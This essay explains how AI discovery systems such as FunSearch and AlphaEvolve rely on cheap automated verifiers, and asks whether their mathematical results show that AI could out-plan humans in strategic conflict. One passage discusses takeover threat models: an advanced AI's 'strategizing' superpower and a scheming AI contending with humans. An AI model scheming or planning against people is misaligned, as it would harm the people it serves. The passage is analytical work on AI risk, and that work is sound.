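# What AI discovery systems show about creativity with and without cheap verifiers

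## What is a cheap verifier, and what is the argument about strategy?

AI discovery systems are programs that look for new results in mathematics, computer science or the natural sciences by producing many candidate answers and keeping those that pass a test. The best-known ones write the candidates with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, have beaten the best human results on several open problems in mathematics, and Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses in biology. Some people think these successes suggest that AI systems will one day out-plan humans in a conflict too. Others think the successes show little about conflict, because a strategy can't be tested as easily as a mathematical construction.

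One geometry problem is to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. The best known answer had an outer side of 3.943 until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 3.931. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) then reduced it to 3.9245. Anyone can check these figures. A proposed packing is a list of 33 numbers, two coordinates and an angle for each small hexagon. The checking program in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which works on the same problem, uses the separating axis theorem, which says that two convex shapes don't overlap exactly when a straight line can pass between them. The program tests all 55 pairs of small hexagons, then confirms that each one lies inside the outer hexagon. If any test fails, *ImprovEvolve* discards the packing. Otherwise, the score is the length of the outer side, and shorter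 is better. A full run of *ImprovEvolve*'s search takes about ten hours on one machine, while checking a finished packing takes seconds at most.

In 1940 Germany deceived the French and British about where its main attack would fall, and sent its army through the Ardennes. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the plan could easily have failed. If the Allied generals had understood it sooner and moved forces back from the Low Countries, they could have encircled the attackers. Germany had no way to test beforehand how the real Allied commanders would react. Weisiger, a political scientist, thinks this is typical of cases where leaders outwit opponents of similar strength. In his view, even an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with human-level ability or better across most fields) would still be gambling, though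 it might find the best gamble available.

### Generators, verifiers and two ways to use them

In a discovery system, the generator is the part that proposes candidates. A verifier is any procedure that tells good candidates from bad ones, whether or not it is a program. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* holds that a mathematical discovery by AI requires either a proof that a computer can confirm or a human expert who certifies the result. Both count as verifiers, but only the computer is a cheap one, meaning fast, automatic, accurate and able to check very many candidates. To get the results in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the language model in FunSearch, and no panel of mathematicians would read a million programs. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve,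 the verifier is code called the evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later and much larger trial of AlphaEvolve, explains that the user typically writes this code.

A system can use a verifier at two different times. In search-time verification, it checks candidates while working on a particular problem. FunSearch is a clear example because Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a frozen model, whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did not change during the search. All the improvement was in the stock of programs that the system had found and kept. Without an evaluator, the system would have no basis for choosing which programs to keep.

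In training-time verification, developers give the model many problems with checkable answers during training, score its attempts, and use the scores as a reward, which makes successful kinds of answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) ranks the collection of verifiable reasoning tasks with the creation of ImageNet, the labelled image collection behind an earlier leap in computer vision, among the changes that shifted the whole field. After training, people may ask the model for things that nobody will ever score, such as a negotiating position or a campaign plan. Much of the dispute about strategy depends on how much of the skill carries over to such tasks, which is an empirical question.

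The two uses can also overlap. Kravatskiy and colleagues mention successors to AlphaEvolve that replace its evolutionary loop with reinforcement learning. These systems use the score on a problem to train the model working on it.

### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of why checking matters is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei. He observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. For other tasks, the effort is about equal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will eventually solve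 every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties, and hexagon packing is his own example of a problem that has them all.

| Property | What it requires | In hexagon packing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | A valid packing with a shorter outer side is better, and nobody disputes it |
| Speed | Checking one solution takes a few seconds | The program tests 55 pairs for overlap and 11 hexagons for containment |
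| Scale | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Each packing needs only its own check, so many computers can share the work |
| Low noise | The result of the check tracks real quality closely | The score is the very length that the problem asks to minimise |
| Continuous reward | Solutions to the same problem can be ranked by how good they are | 3.931 beats 3.943 and loses to 3.9245 |

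Continuous reward is perhaps the least strict of the five properties. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to give a proof attempt an informative enough score. But *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that two other DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, though they took much longer than the contest allows. Wei's solution is to average pass-or-fail results over many examples, which gives a continuous score. The other properties aren't fixed either, since people can sometimes make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a program.

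Despite its name, verifier's law is a conjecture from experience, not a theorem. Wei calls it "not hard to believe". His explanation is that neural networks learn most when they can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information about what worked. As evidence, he points out that AI systems have now solved most of the benchmarks (standard test sets) that researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore covers mostly verifiable tasks and offers little evidence about others. Verifiability also has no unit of measurement, so it is hard to say what "proportional" means in Wei's formulation. And because the law applies only to solvable tasks, a defender can dismiss most counterexamples by saying that the problem has no solution.

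Wei words his law in terms of training, but AlphaEvolve, his most prominent example, is a search system. He is aware of the difference. He describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and compares its method to overfitting, where a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. This does no harm in scientific discovery, since people may only want one unsolved problem solved. But such a result does not by itself show how the same model would do on a different problem without an evaluator.

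### What counts as creative

In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Psychologists commonly require only novelty and value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), and Boden adds surprise. Her definition suits this subject because it can be applied to what a system produces without deciding whether a machine is "really" creative, a question Boden herself sets aside.

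An idea can be new to whoever has it or new in all of human history. The 3.931 packing was, as far as anyone knows, historically new. A strategist's plan often doesn't have to be, since a plan from an old book may still work if this particular opponent does not expect it. Ideas also differ in how surprising they are, from an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, to an unexplored possibility within an existing style of thinking, to an idea that the old style ruled out.

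Verifiers are used to judge value. More than a decade before FunSearch, Boden wrote that it is fairly easy to write an evolutionary program that transforms images in startling ways, but very hard to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to pick out the good ones. In art, therefore, a person did the selecting. In science, she adds, people can often state the criteria well enough for a program to apply them, and biochemists were already using such programs to help design drug molecules.

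"Valuable" is an awkward word for hostile plans, and philosophers have argued about it using the example of ingenious methods of torture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Paisley Livingston requires only that a creative product be an effective means to its maker's end, whether or not that end is moral. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird go further and say that a new device could be creative even if it did not work. Livingston's reading is the useful one for questions about conflict, because a brilliant plan that fails gives its maker no advantage. A creative strategy, then, is effective, new at least to the people it is aimed at, and unexpected by them.

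### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument about strategy goes as follows.

1. AI systems made their celebrated discoveries in domains where cheap verifiers exist.
2. Checking by those verifiers was essential to the discoveries, and the generator alone would not have made them.
3. Strategic conflict, a contest over real stakes between opponents who hide information, adapt to one another and may deceive, has no cheap verifier.
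4. Therefore the discoveries are weak evidence that AI systems can be creative in strategic conflict.

Much of the material for the first two steps comes from the people who built the systems. Novikov and colleagues call automated evaluation a key advantage of AlphaEvolve but also a limitation, since it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* expresses this limitation as a formula in which the science open to such systems is a subset of the domains that have evaluators. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that checking is needed because language models tend to confabulate, or make plausible but false statements, and they pair the model with an evaluator to filter these out.

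The claim about conflict goes back to an essay from before FunSearch, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. The essay divides work into two kinds. Software developers, architects and engineers make things that others can judge on their merits. Leaders of companies and countries choose strategies, and a strategy "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented".

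This matters because it affects whether an AI with superhuman creativity would also be superhuman at planning against humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed several "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might develop, including hacking, technology research and "strategizing", which means making long-term plans for distant goals. If creativity is one general power, a system that finds packings no geometer had found should in time make plans that no general or head of government would foresee. Ordinary defences would then be unlikely to stop it, and safety would depend almost entirely on its not wanting to harm people. If creativity instead depends on having a verifier in each domain, ability will be uneven. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Starting from a similar picture, Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between a scheming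 AI and humans who have powerful AI tools of their own. They say prevention (such as software proved secure) and deterrence would still have much of their value in that contest.

How far the argument reaches depends on which conclusion one takes from it. The weak conclusion is that the discoveries do not show strategic ability. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Write S for the claim that AI systems will be able to plan creatively in strategic conflict, and D for the discoveries. Then

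odds of S given D = prior odds of S × P(D | S) / P(D | not S).

If good evaluators would have led to the discoveries whether or not S is true, the fraction on the right is close to 1 and the discoveries should not change anyone's estimate of S much. Suppose, for illustration, that the fraction is 1.2. Someone who gave S a 30 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 34 per cent, and someone who began at 90 per cent should now be at about 92. So a person can accept the weak conclusion and still be almost certain that superhuman AI strategists are coming, provided they have other reasons for that certainty.

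The four steps above do not establish the strong conclusion that AI will lack strategic ability. That conclusion also requires the premise that AI cannot become superhuman in a domain without a cheap verifier in that same domain. Nothing else could then make up for the lack of one, including training on checkable problems of other kinds, feedback that is slow and hard to obtain, and everything people have written about war and politics. Verifier's law implies only that tasks that are hard to verify will be harder to train for, not that AI will never master them.

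Barak and Edelman hold a position between the two. They say an AI could form and carry out long-term plans, but argue that it would not have a strong advantage in planning over people with good tools. Part of their case is about verification, since current training methods are better suited to goals that someone can grade. Their other arguments are not about discovery systems. One is that the world is chaotic enough that, past a certain horizon, even a very capable planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They also cite Swedish army test scores. Men who later ran firms of 250 or more employees had averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned roughly three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a hint that raw cognitive ability matters less in jobs with long horizons.

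## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work, and what have they found?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use evolutionary code search, in which a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones go into the next round. FunSearch is the older and simpler system, and its best-known results are about cap sets.

There are nine points whose two coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Addition wraps around, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points form a line if their first coordinates add up to 0 and their second coordinates do too. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line because both sums are 3, which wraps around to 0. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set that can't grow, because adding (2,2) would complete the line above and adding any of the other four unused points would also complete a line.

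The cap set problem is to find how large such a set can get when the points have more coordinates. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 3^8 = 6,561 points, so there are 2^6561 possible sets, too many to try. But a single set is easy to check. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so for a set of 512 points, a program only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is not in the set.

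### One round of FunSearch

The user gives FunSearch a skeleton, a program whose fixed parts do the routine work. For cap sets, the skeleton assigns each point a priority, sorts the points from highest to lowest, and adds each in turn unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. Suppose the order on the nine-point grid is (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,0), (1,1) and so on. The skeleton takes the first two points, skips (0,2), takes (1,0) and (1,1), and skips the rest.

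On this small grid every order leads to a set of four. In eight dimensions the order makes a great difference, and it depends entirely on the priority function, the short piece of code that computes the priorities. This function is the only part that the language model rewrites. The starting version gives every point a priority of 0. One round then goes like this:

1. FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate populations, or islands. It picks an island at random and takes two priority functions from it.
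2. It puts both functions into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the opening line of a version 2 that has no content yet.
3. The language model writes version 2. With two earlier versions in view, it can pick up patterns that they share and combine their ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function in several dimensions, checks that each result really is a cap set, and counts its points. It discards any function that crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
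5. FunSearch combines the counts into one score, for instance by averaging them, and stores the function on the island that its parents came from.

The islands keep the search from settling on one idea too early. They all start with a copy of the same program and then develop separately. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, wipes the worse half, and restarts each wiped island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running separate small experiments, ending the unpromising ones early and giving the good ones more time.

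The choice of parents also has to balance quality against variety. Within an island, FunSearch groups together all programs that have the same score on every input. It then picks group i, whose overall score is s_i, with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

The temperature T determines how much a higher score raises a group's chance of being picked. If one group scores 10 points more than another, FunSearch is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it when T is 10, and about 148 times as likely when T is 2. T falls steadily as programs accumulate on the island, then resets to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying many ideas and refining the best ones. Within the chosen group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs.

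FunSearch doesn't require unusual equipment. In a typical experiment, 15 copies of the language model wrote programs while 150 ordinary processors scored them. Repeating one of the larger experiments, with about two million programs, would take two days of rented computing and cost $800 to $1,400, according to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues.

### What FunSearch found

In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets, which have 9, 20, 45, 112 and 236 points. In eight dimensions it found one with 512 points, where the previous record was 496. The 496-point set was a complicated combination of cap sets from lower dimensions, while FunSearch built its set from scratch.

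However, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, it takes about 103 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The failures matter little for cap sets, because the evaluator immediately identifies the successful runs. They would matter much more to someone with 140 untested plans, who would not know which four were good.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the supremum of c_n^(1/n), which is roughly the factor by which the set grows with each new dimension. Mathematicians had proved that the capacity is between 2.2180 and 2.756. The new record in eight dimensions doesn't raise the lower bound, because it gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is less than the 2.195 from the old 112-point set in six dimensions.

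Better lower bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into enormous ones. An admissible set consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, each of length n with w nonzero entries. No two strings may have their nonzero entries in the same places. And any three strings must have a position where their entries are all different or where exactly one of them is nonzero. A full admissible set has one string for each way of choosing where the nonzero entries go, which makes 792 strings when n is 12 and w is 7. FunSearch found a full set of this size, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

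The researchers then read the program that had produced the set. It handled the twelve positions in four groups of three, and they discovered that the set stays the same when the entries rotate within any of these groups. Fewer than 1 per cent of full sets of this size have this symmetry. The researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, so it could work with strings of length 24. The bound rose to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the bound is still far below 2.756. All 15 runs on admissible sets beat the old bound, so this problem was much easier for FunSearch than the direct search in eight dimensions.

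The symmetry would have been hard to spot in the raw answer, because the set for length 24 contains more than 200,000 strings. The program that generates it is a few lines long. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch works largely because good solutions to structured problems often have short descriptions, and a search through short programs is more likely to find them than a search through long lists of numbers.

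FunSearch also found a better method for online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's rule does so only if the item almost fills the bin. Otherwise it usually puts the item in a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fit. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 0.03 per cent, compared with 3.79 per cent for best fit.

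FunSearch developed this rule on sets of only 5,000 items, and the rule also did well on cases that played no part in the search. A strategist needs a similar kind of generalization, since a policy has to work in situations that nobody has tried. But the new items came from the same distribution as the old ones, and they didn't adapt to the rule.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

FunSearch's developers say it works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and one small part that can evolve inside a skeleton. AlphaEvolve still needs a score, but its evaluator can be slower and the evolving part can be larger. Novikov and colleagues describe the differences as follows.

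| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time for one evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | A small one, with no benefit from a larger one | The best available, with better results from better models |
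| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their test results and background on the problem |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the parts of the code that may change. The model then proposes edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional better ones. To save time, the evaluator can give each new program some easy tests first and run the more demanding ones only if it does well. Because AlphaEvolve needs so few samples, it is practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating one program.

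Scoring programs on several measures can help even if the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, so a prompt containing a mix of them leads the model to more varied proposals.

AlphaEvolve takes only thousands of samples, as the table shows, but each sample can involve many checks in the way mathematicians have mostly used it, so it does not need far less checking than FunSearch. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this use "search mode". The model writes a program that searches for a graph or a packing, rather than one that builds it directly. Each search program starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds.

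This arrangement makes up for the slowness of language models. A single call to the model produces a search program that can try and score millions of constructions by itself, so a few thousand calls can involve billions of checks. The programs also specialise, with early ones making large improvements to crude constructions and later ones making fine adjustments to good ones. However, mathematicians can learn little from a chain of search programs about why the final construction is good, although they can still study the construction itself.

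In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that gives a good construction for every size n. The evaluator tests the program on a range of sizes. Ideally, the model finds a pattern in its solutions for small n and turns it into a general formula. This is harder than search mode, but a formula is more valuable to mathematicians than a record for one size, because they can try to prove that it always works.

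### Faster multiplication and fuller data centres

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses complex numbers and takes only 48.

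Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method also works when the matrix entries are themselves large blocks, so the saving recurs at every level. For matrices with N rows, the number of multiplications grows like N^2.807 with the 49-multiplication method and N^2.792 with the 48-multiplication method.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a numerical optimiser. Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term, and the optimiser searches for such sums. The evaluator started each optimiser from many random points and recorded the smallest number of terms it reached and how often it did so. The evaluator also rounded the entries to integers or half-integers to make the resulting method exact. The same approach improved the best known number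 of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. The model needed 15 successive code changes to produce one of the improved optimisers.

AlphaEvolve's record of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices holds only for certain kinds of arithmetic and method. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had already reached 47, but only in an arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues add that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but these don't work on blocks, so the saving can't be repeated within larger matrices. Among methods that do work on blocks, AlphaEvolve's was the first improvement on Strassen's for 4×4 matrices in 56 years.

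The clearest practical result came from Google's data centres. A scheduler has to assign each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processor time goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores the possible machines for each job, and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The winning function is

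score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor time that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms penalise imbalance. A job that would take half of each gets a score of −3. If it would take 10 per cent of the processor time and 90 per cent of the memory, the score is about −10.1, so the scheduler would rather put it elsewhere.

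The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google's engineers then tested the function on more recent data that the search had not used, and later deployed it across the company. On average it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The results on real machines confirmed the simulator's predictions. Mistakes would have done little harm, because the function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. Other programs from AlphaEvolve sped up a key calculation in the training of Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

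### Sixty-seven problems

The mathematicians Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too, which a list of records leaves out. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short of it for 8.

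Most of AlphaEvolve's records are small improvements. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It lowered the upper bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of the 67 results in a few months. He and his colleagues weren't experts in many of the fields, but got comparable results in a day or two per problem.

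The 67 problems don't represent mathematics as a whole, because the team could express most of them as a search for an object with a high score, and this suits only some questions. AlphaEvolve could usually work on only one side of a problem, since a construction proves that something is possible but not that nothing better exists. It also struggled when the score did not change smoothly as a construction improved. The success rate of 59 in 67 therefore applies to problems that mathematicians have chosen and prepared for AlphaEvolve, often with expert advice.

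Some of AlphaEvolve's geometry records also didn't last. The Berlin research institute ZIB reports that researchers beat AlphaEvolve on several problems, including circle packing, within weeks of Google's announcement. They used a conventional optimisation program, FICO Xpress, after writing the problems in a form it could solve. This suggests that very different search methods can benefit greatly from an exact definition of what counts as a better solution.

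The four mathematicians conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were already within reach, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. In Boden's terms, it mostly combines familiar ideas and explores existing styles of thinking. A possible exception is the unexpected structure that mathematicians later noticed in its code for a problem about permutations.

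### From a pattern to a proof

Scores on particular cases can lead to a general theorem, though they can't prove it. The team's work on Kakeya sets went all the way from a pattern to a computer-checked proof. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. On the nine-point grid, lines run in four directions, and the smallest Kakeya sets have 7 points. One such set is every point except (1,2) and (2,1).

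The same problem exists for every prime number p, with coordinates from 0 to p − 1, and in any number of dimensions. AlphaEvolve worked on it in generalizer mode, and the evaluator averaged the relative sizes of the sets over many large primes. In three dimensions, it found several new constructions. One of them works for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and shows that a Kakeya set needs at most

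p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, followed by an error of up to some multiple of p, so the improvement is real but affects only the smallest part of the formula.

At this stage, the construction was known to work only for the primes the evaluator had tried. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which produced a formula for the size of the set and a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The formula matched the actual sizes for several primes, which gave the mathematicians some confidence in the proof. To be certain, they used DeepMind's AlphaProof to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof passed this check, so its correctness does not depend on trusting AlphaEvolve or Deep Think.

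This last step was possible because the argument was long but fairly elementary, and Lean's library already contained everything it needed. In four dimensions, that was no longer true. AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points, plus an error of the order of p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, which explained the unusual error term. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. And without an exact formula for the size, the mathematicians couldn't compare it with computed values either. They had to read the proof and check it themselves, and they did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

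So within one project, adding a single dimension was enough to replace a quick automated verifier with expert human labour. The evaluator could still measure the size of any particular set in four dimensions as easily as before, but confirming the general claim, which the mathematicians cared about most, had become laborious. The construction was also less novel than it first seemed. It matched a published construction everywhere except in a three-dimensional part of the space, and was fairly similar there too, although the team had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper describing it.

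A finite construction sometimes leads more directly to a general theorem, because an existing argument covers the general part and needs only one object with the right properties. According to Google Research, AlphaEvolve has found and verified structures of this kind that improve what computer scientists can prove about how hard it is to solve certain optimisation problems even approximately.

### Google's claims in 2026

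In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported better lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers. One of them, R(3,13), is the smallest party size that guarantees either 3 guests who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers. Mathematicians can raise the lower bound by finding a larger party that has neither. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, AlphaEvolve raised the bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61 and the other four by one each. The old records were between 6 and 20 years old.

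In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues published a list of results from science, industry and Google itself. It is the company's own account of its product, with few details about how anyone made the measurements. The claims include these:

- AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and this reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent.
- It improved a neural network that proposes settings for electricity grids. The share of proposals that satisfied all the constraints of the problem rose from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent.
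- It proposed an unusual circuit design that Google built into the next generation of its AI chips.
- It suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, which Google used for molecular simulations on its Willow processor.
- The company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent, a saving of more than 15,000 kilometres a year.

These claims differ in how closely the measurement matches what people want. A shorter delivery route is almost the goal itself. For electricity, satisfying the constraints is only a necessary first step towards a stable grid, and Google says in a companion post that AlphaEvolve has shown its potential to stabilise grids "in simulations". The chip claim goes further than an earlier one. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary parts from a chip circuit, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that the usual design software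 had independently found the same simplification.

In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) described how teams of AI agents had improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Shirobokov had also worked on AlphaEvolve. The agents ran on Gemini 4 and made some operations up to 290 times more efficient, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), and they used Lean to prove the algorithms correct. This is again Google's claim about its own work, but outsiders can check a Lean proof without relying on Google, provided they have the proof and agree that it states the right theorem.

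### What AlphaEvolve can't work on

These projects were varied, but all of them had a score that a computer could calculate. *Quantify the optimization target*, part of Google Cloud's user documentation for AlphaEvolve, now explicitly requires customers to have a program that scores every candidate without human help. AlphaEvolve can't search for better solutions if a person has to judge the quality of each one.

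The documentation describes four ways to obtain a score: calculating it with a formula, measuring how fast a program runs, using a simulation or other reliable substitute, and testing a model on data it wasn't trained on. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes because a slow evaluator delays the whole search, although AlphaEvolve can handle much longer evaluations.

AlphaEvolve can also take human taste into account. If an expert can't write a scoring formula but can say which of two designs is better, the customer can record the expert's choices across many pairs and fit a statistical model to them. The model predicts which designs the expert would prefer, and AlphaEvolve uses those predictions as the score, so the expert does all the judging before the search begins. Google Cloud recommends this over asking a language model to grade the candidates directly, which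 it considers slow, inconsistent and easy to exploit.

The fitted model is a proxy, however, based only on the expert's preferences among the designs in the original pairs, and a long search may produce designs that look nothing like those. It also can't be better than the expert's judgement about what will work. If a customer can't get a score in any of these ways, Google Cloud advises building a simulation or a substitute measure before returning to AlphaEvolve.

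## How much of the success comes from the evaluator, and how much from the model?

Suppose a language model writes a million candidate solutions to a problem, and one candidate in 100,000 is right. About ten of the million are then right, and a perfect check finds them. A check that also passes 1 per cent of the wrong candidates returns those ten along with about 10,000 wrong ones. A planner who can try only one candidate and has no check succeeds one time in 100,000.

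If a check never rejects a right answer, then

odds that a passing candidate is right = odds before the check ÷ share of wrong candidates that pass.

A check that passes 1 per cent of wrong candidates therefore improves the odds a hundredfold. Whether that is enough depends on the generator. The table gives the figures for a million candidates.

| Right candidates from the generator | Right answers in the million | Wrong answers that pass the 1 per cent check | Chance that a passing candidate is right | Chance that one unchecked attempt is right |
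|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 50% |

With a perfect check, all four generators solve the problem, and the weaker ones just need more computing. The best generator is 50,000 times as likely as the worst to succeed in a single unchecked attempt. A second check with the same error rate would cut the 10,000 false answers to about 100, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.

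An excellent check could therefore make up for a mediocre model, or the other way around, and the finished discovery would look the same. To tell these cases apart, researchers run ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged.

### Taking FunSearch apart

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on symmetric admissible sets with strings of length 15, each with 10 nonzero entries. A full set has 3,003 strings. They ran each version of FunSearch five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

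| Version | Runs that found a full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (every prompt contains only the starting program) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the model has to write code that lists the strings in order) | 0 of 5 |

Removing the skeleton or the evolution hurt results the most. With only five runs per version, the difference between two successes and one could easily be luck.

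All of these versions used the evaluator. Even without evolution, FunSearch scored every program and kept the best one, but it never showed the model any of its earlier successes. The experiment therefore measures what the evaluator adds by guiding the search, beyond what it adds by selecting the best program at the end.

Steering changes the arithmetic above, which assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being right. The computer scientist Ernest Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on this problem from its developers and reports them in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). The starting program produced a set 1,161 strings short of the full size. The best set was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548 calls. The search completed the set after 1,732,100 calls. So the first 840 calls closed 60 per cent of the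 gap, while the last 75 strings took about 95 per cent of the calls.

*DeltaEvolve* reports an experiment that varied the prompt in an AlphaEvolve-style search. When the prompt contained the best earlier programs without their scores, the results were about as good as with them. Performance collapsed when the prompt instead contained randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores. The model apparently gets little from seeing the scores but benefits from good examples, which the system needs the evaluator to identify.

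### How much the model matters

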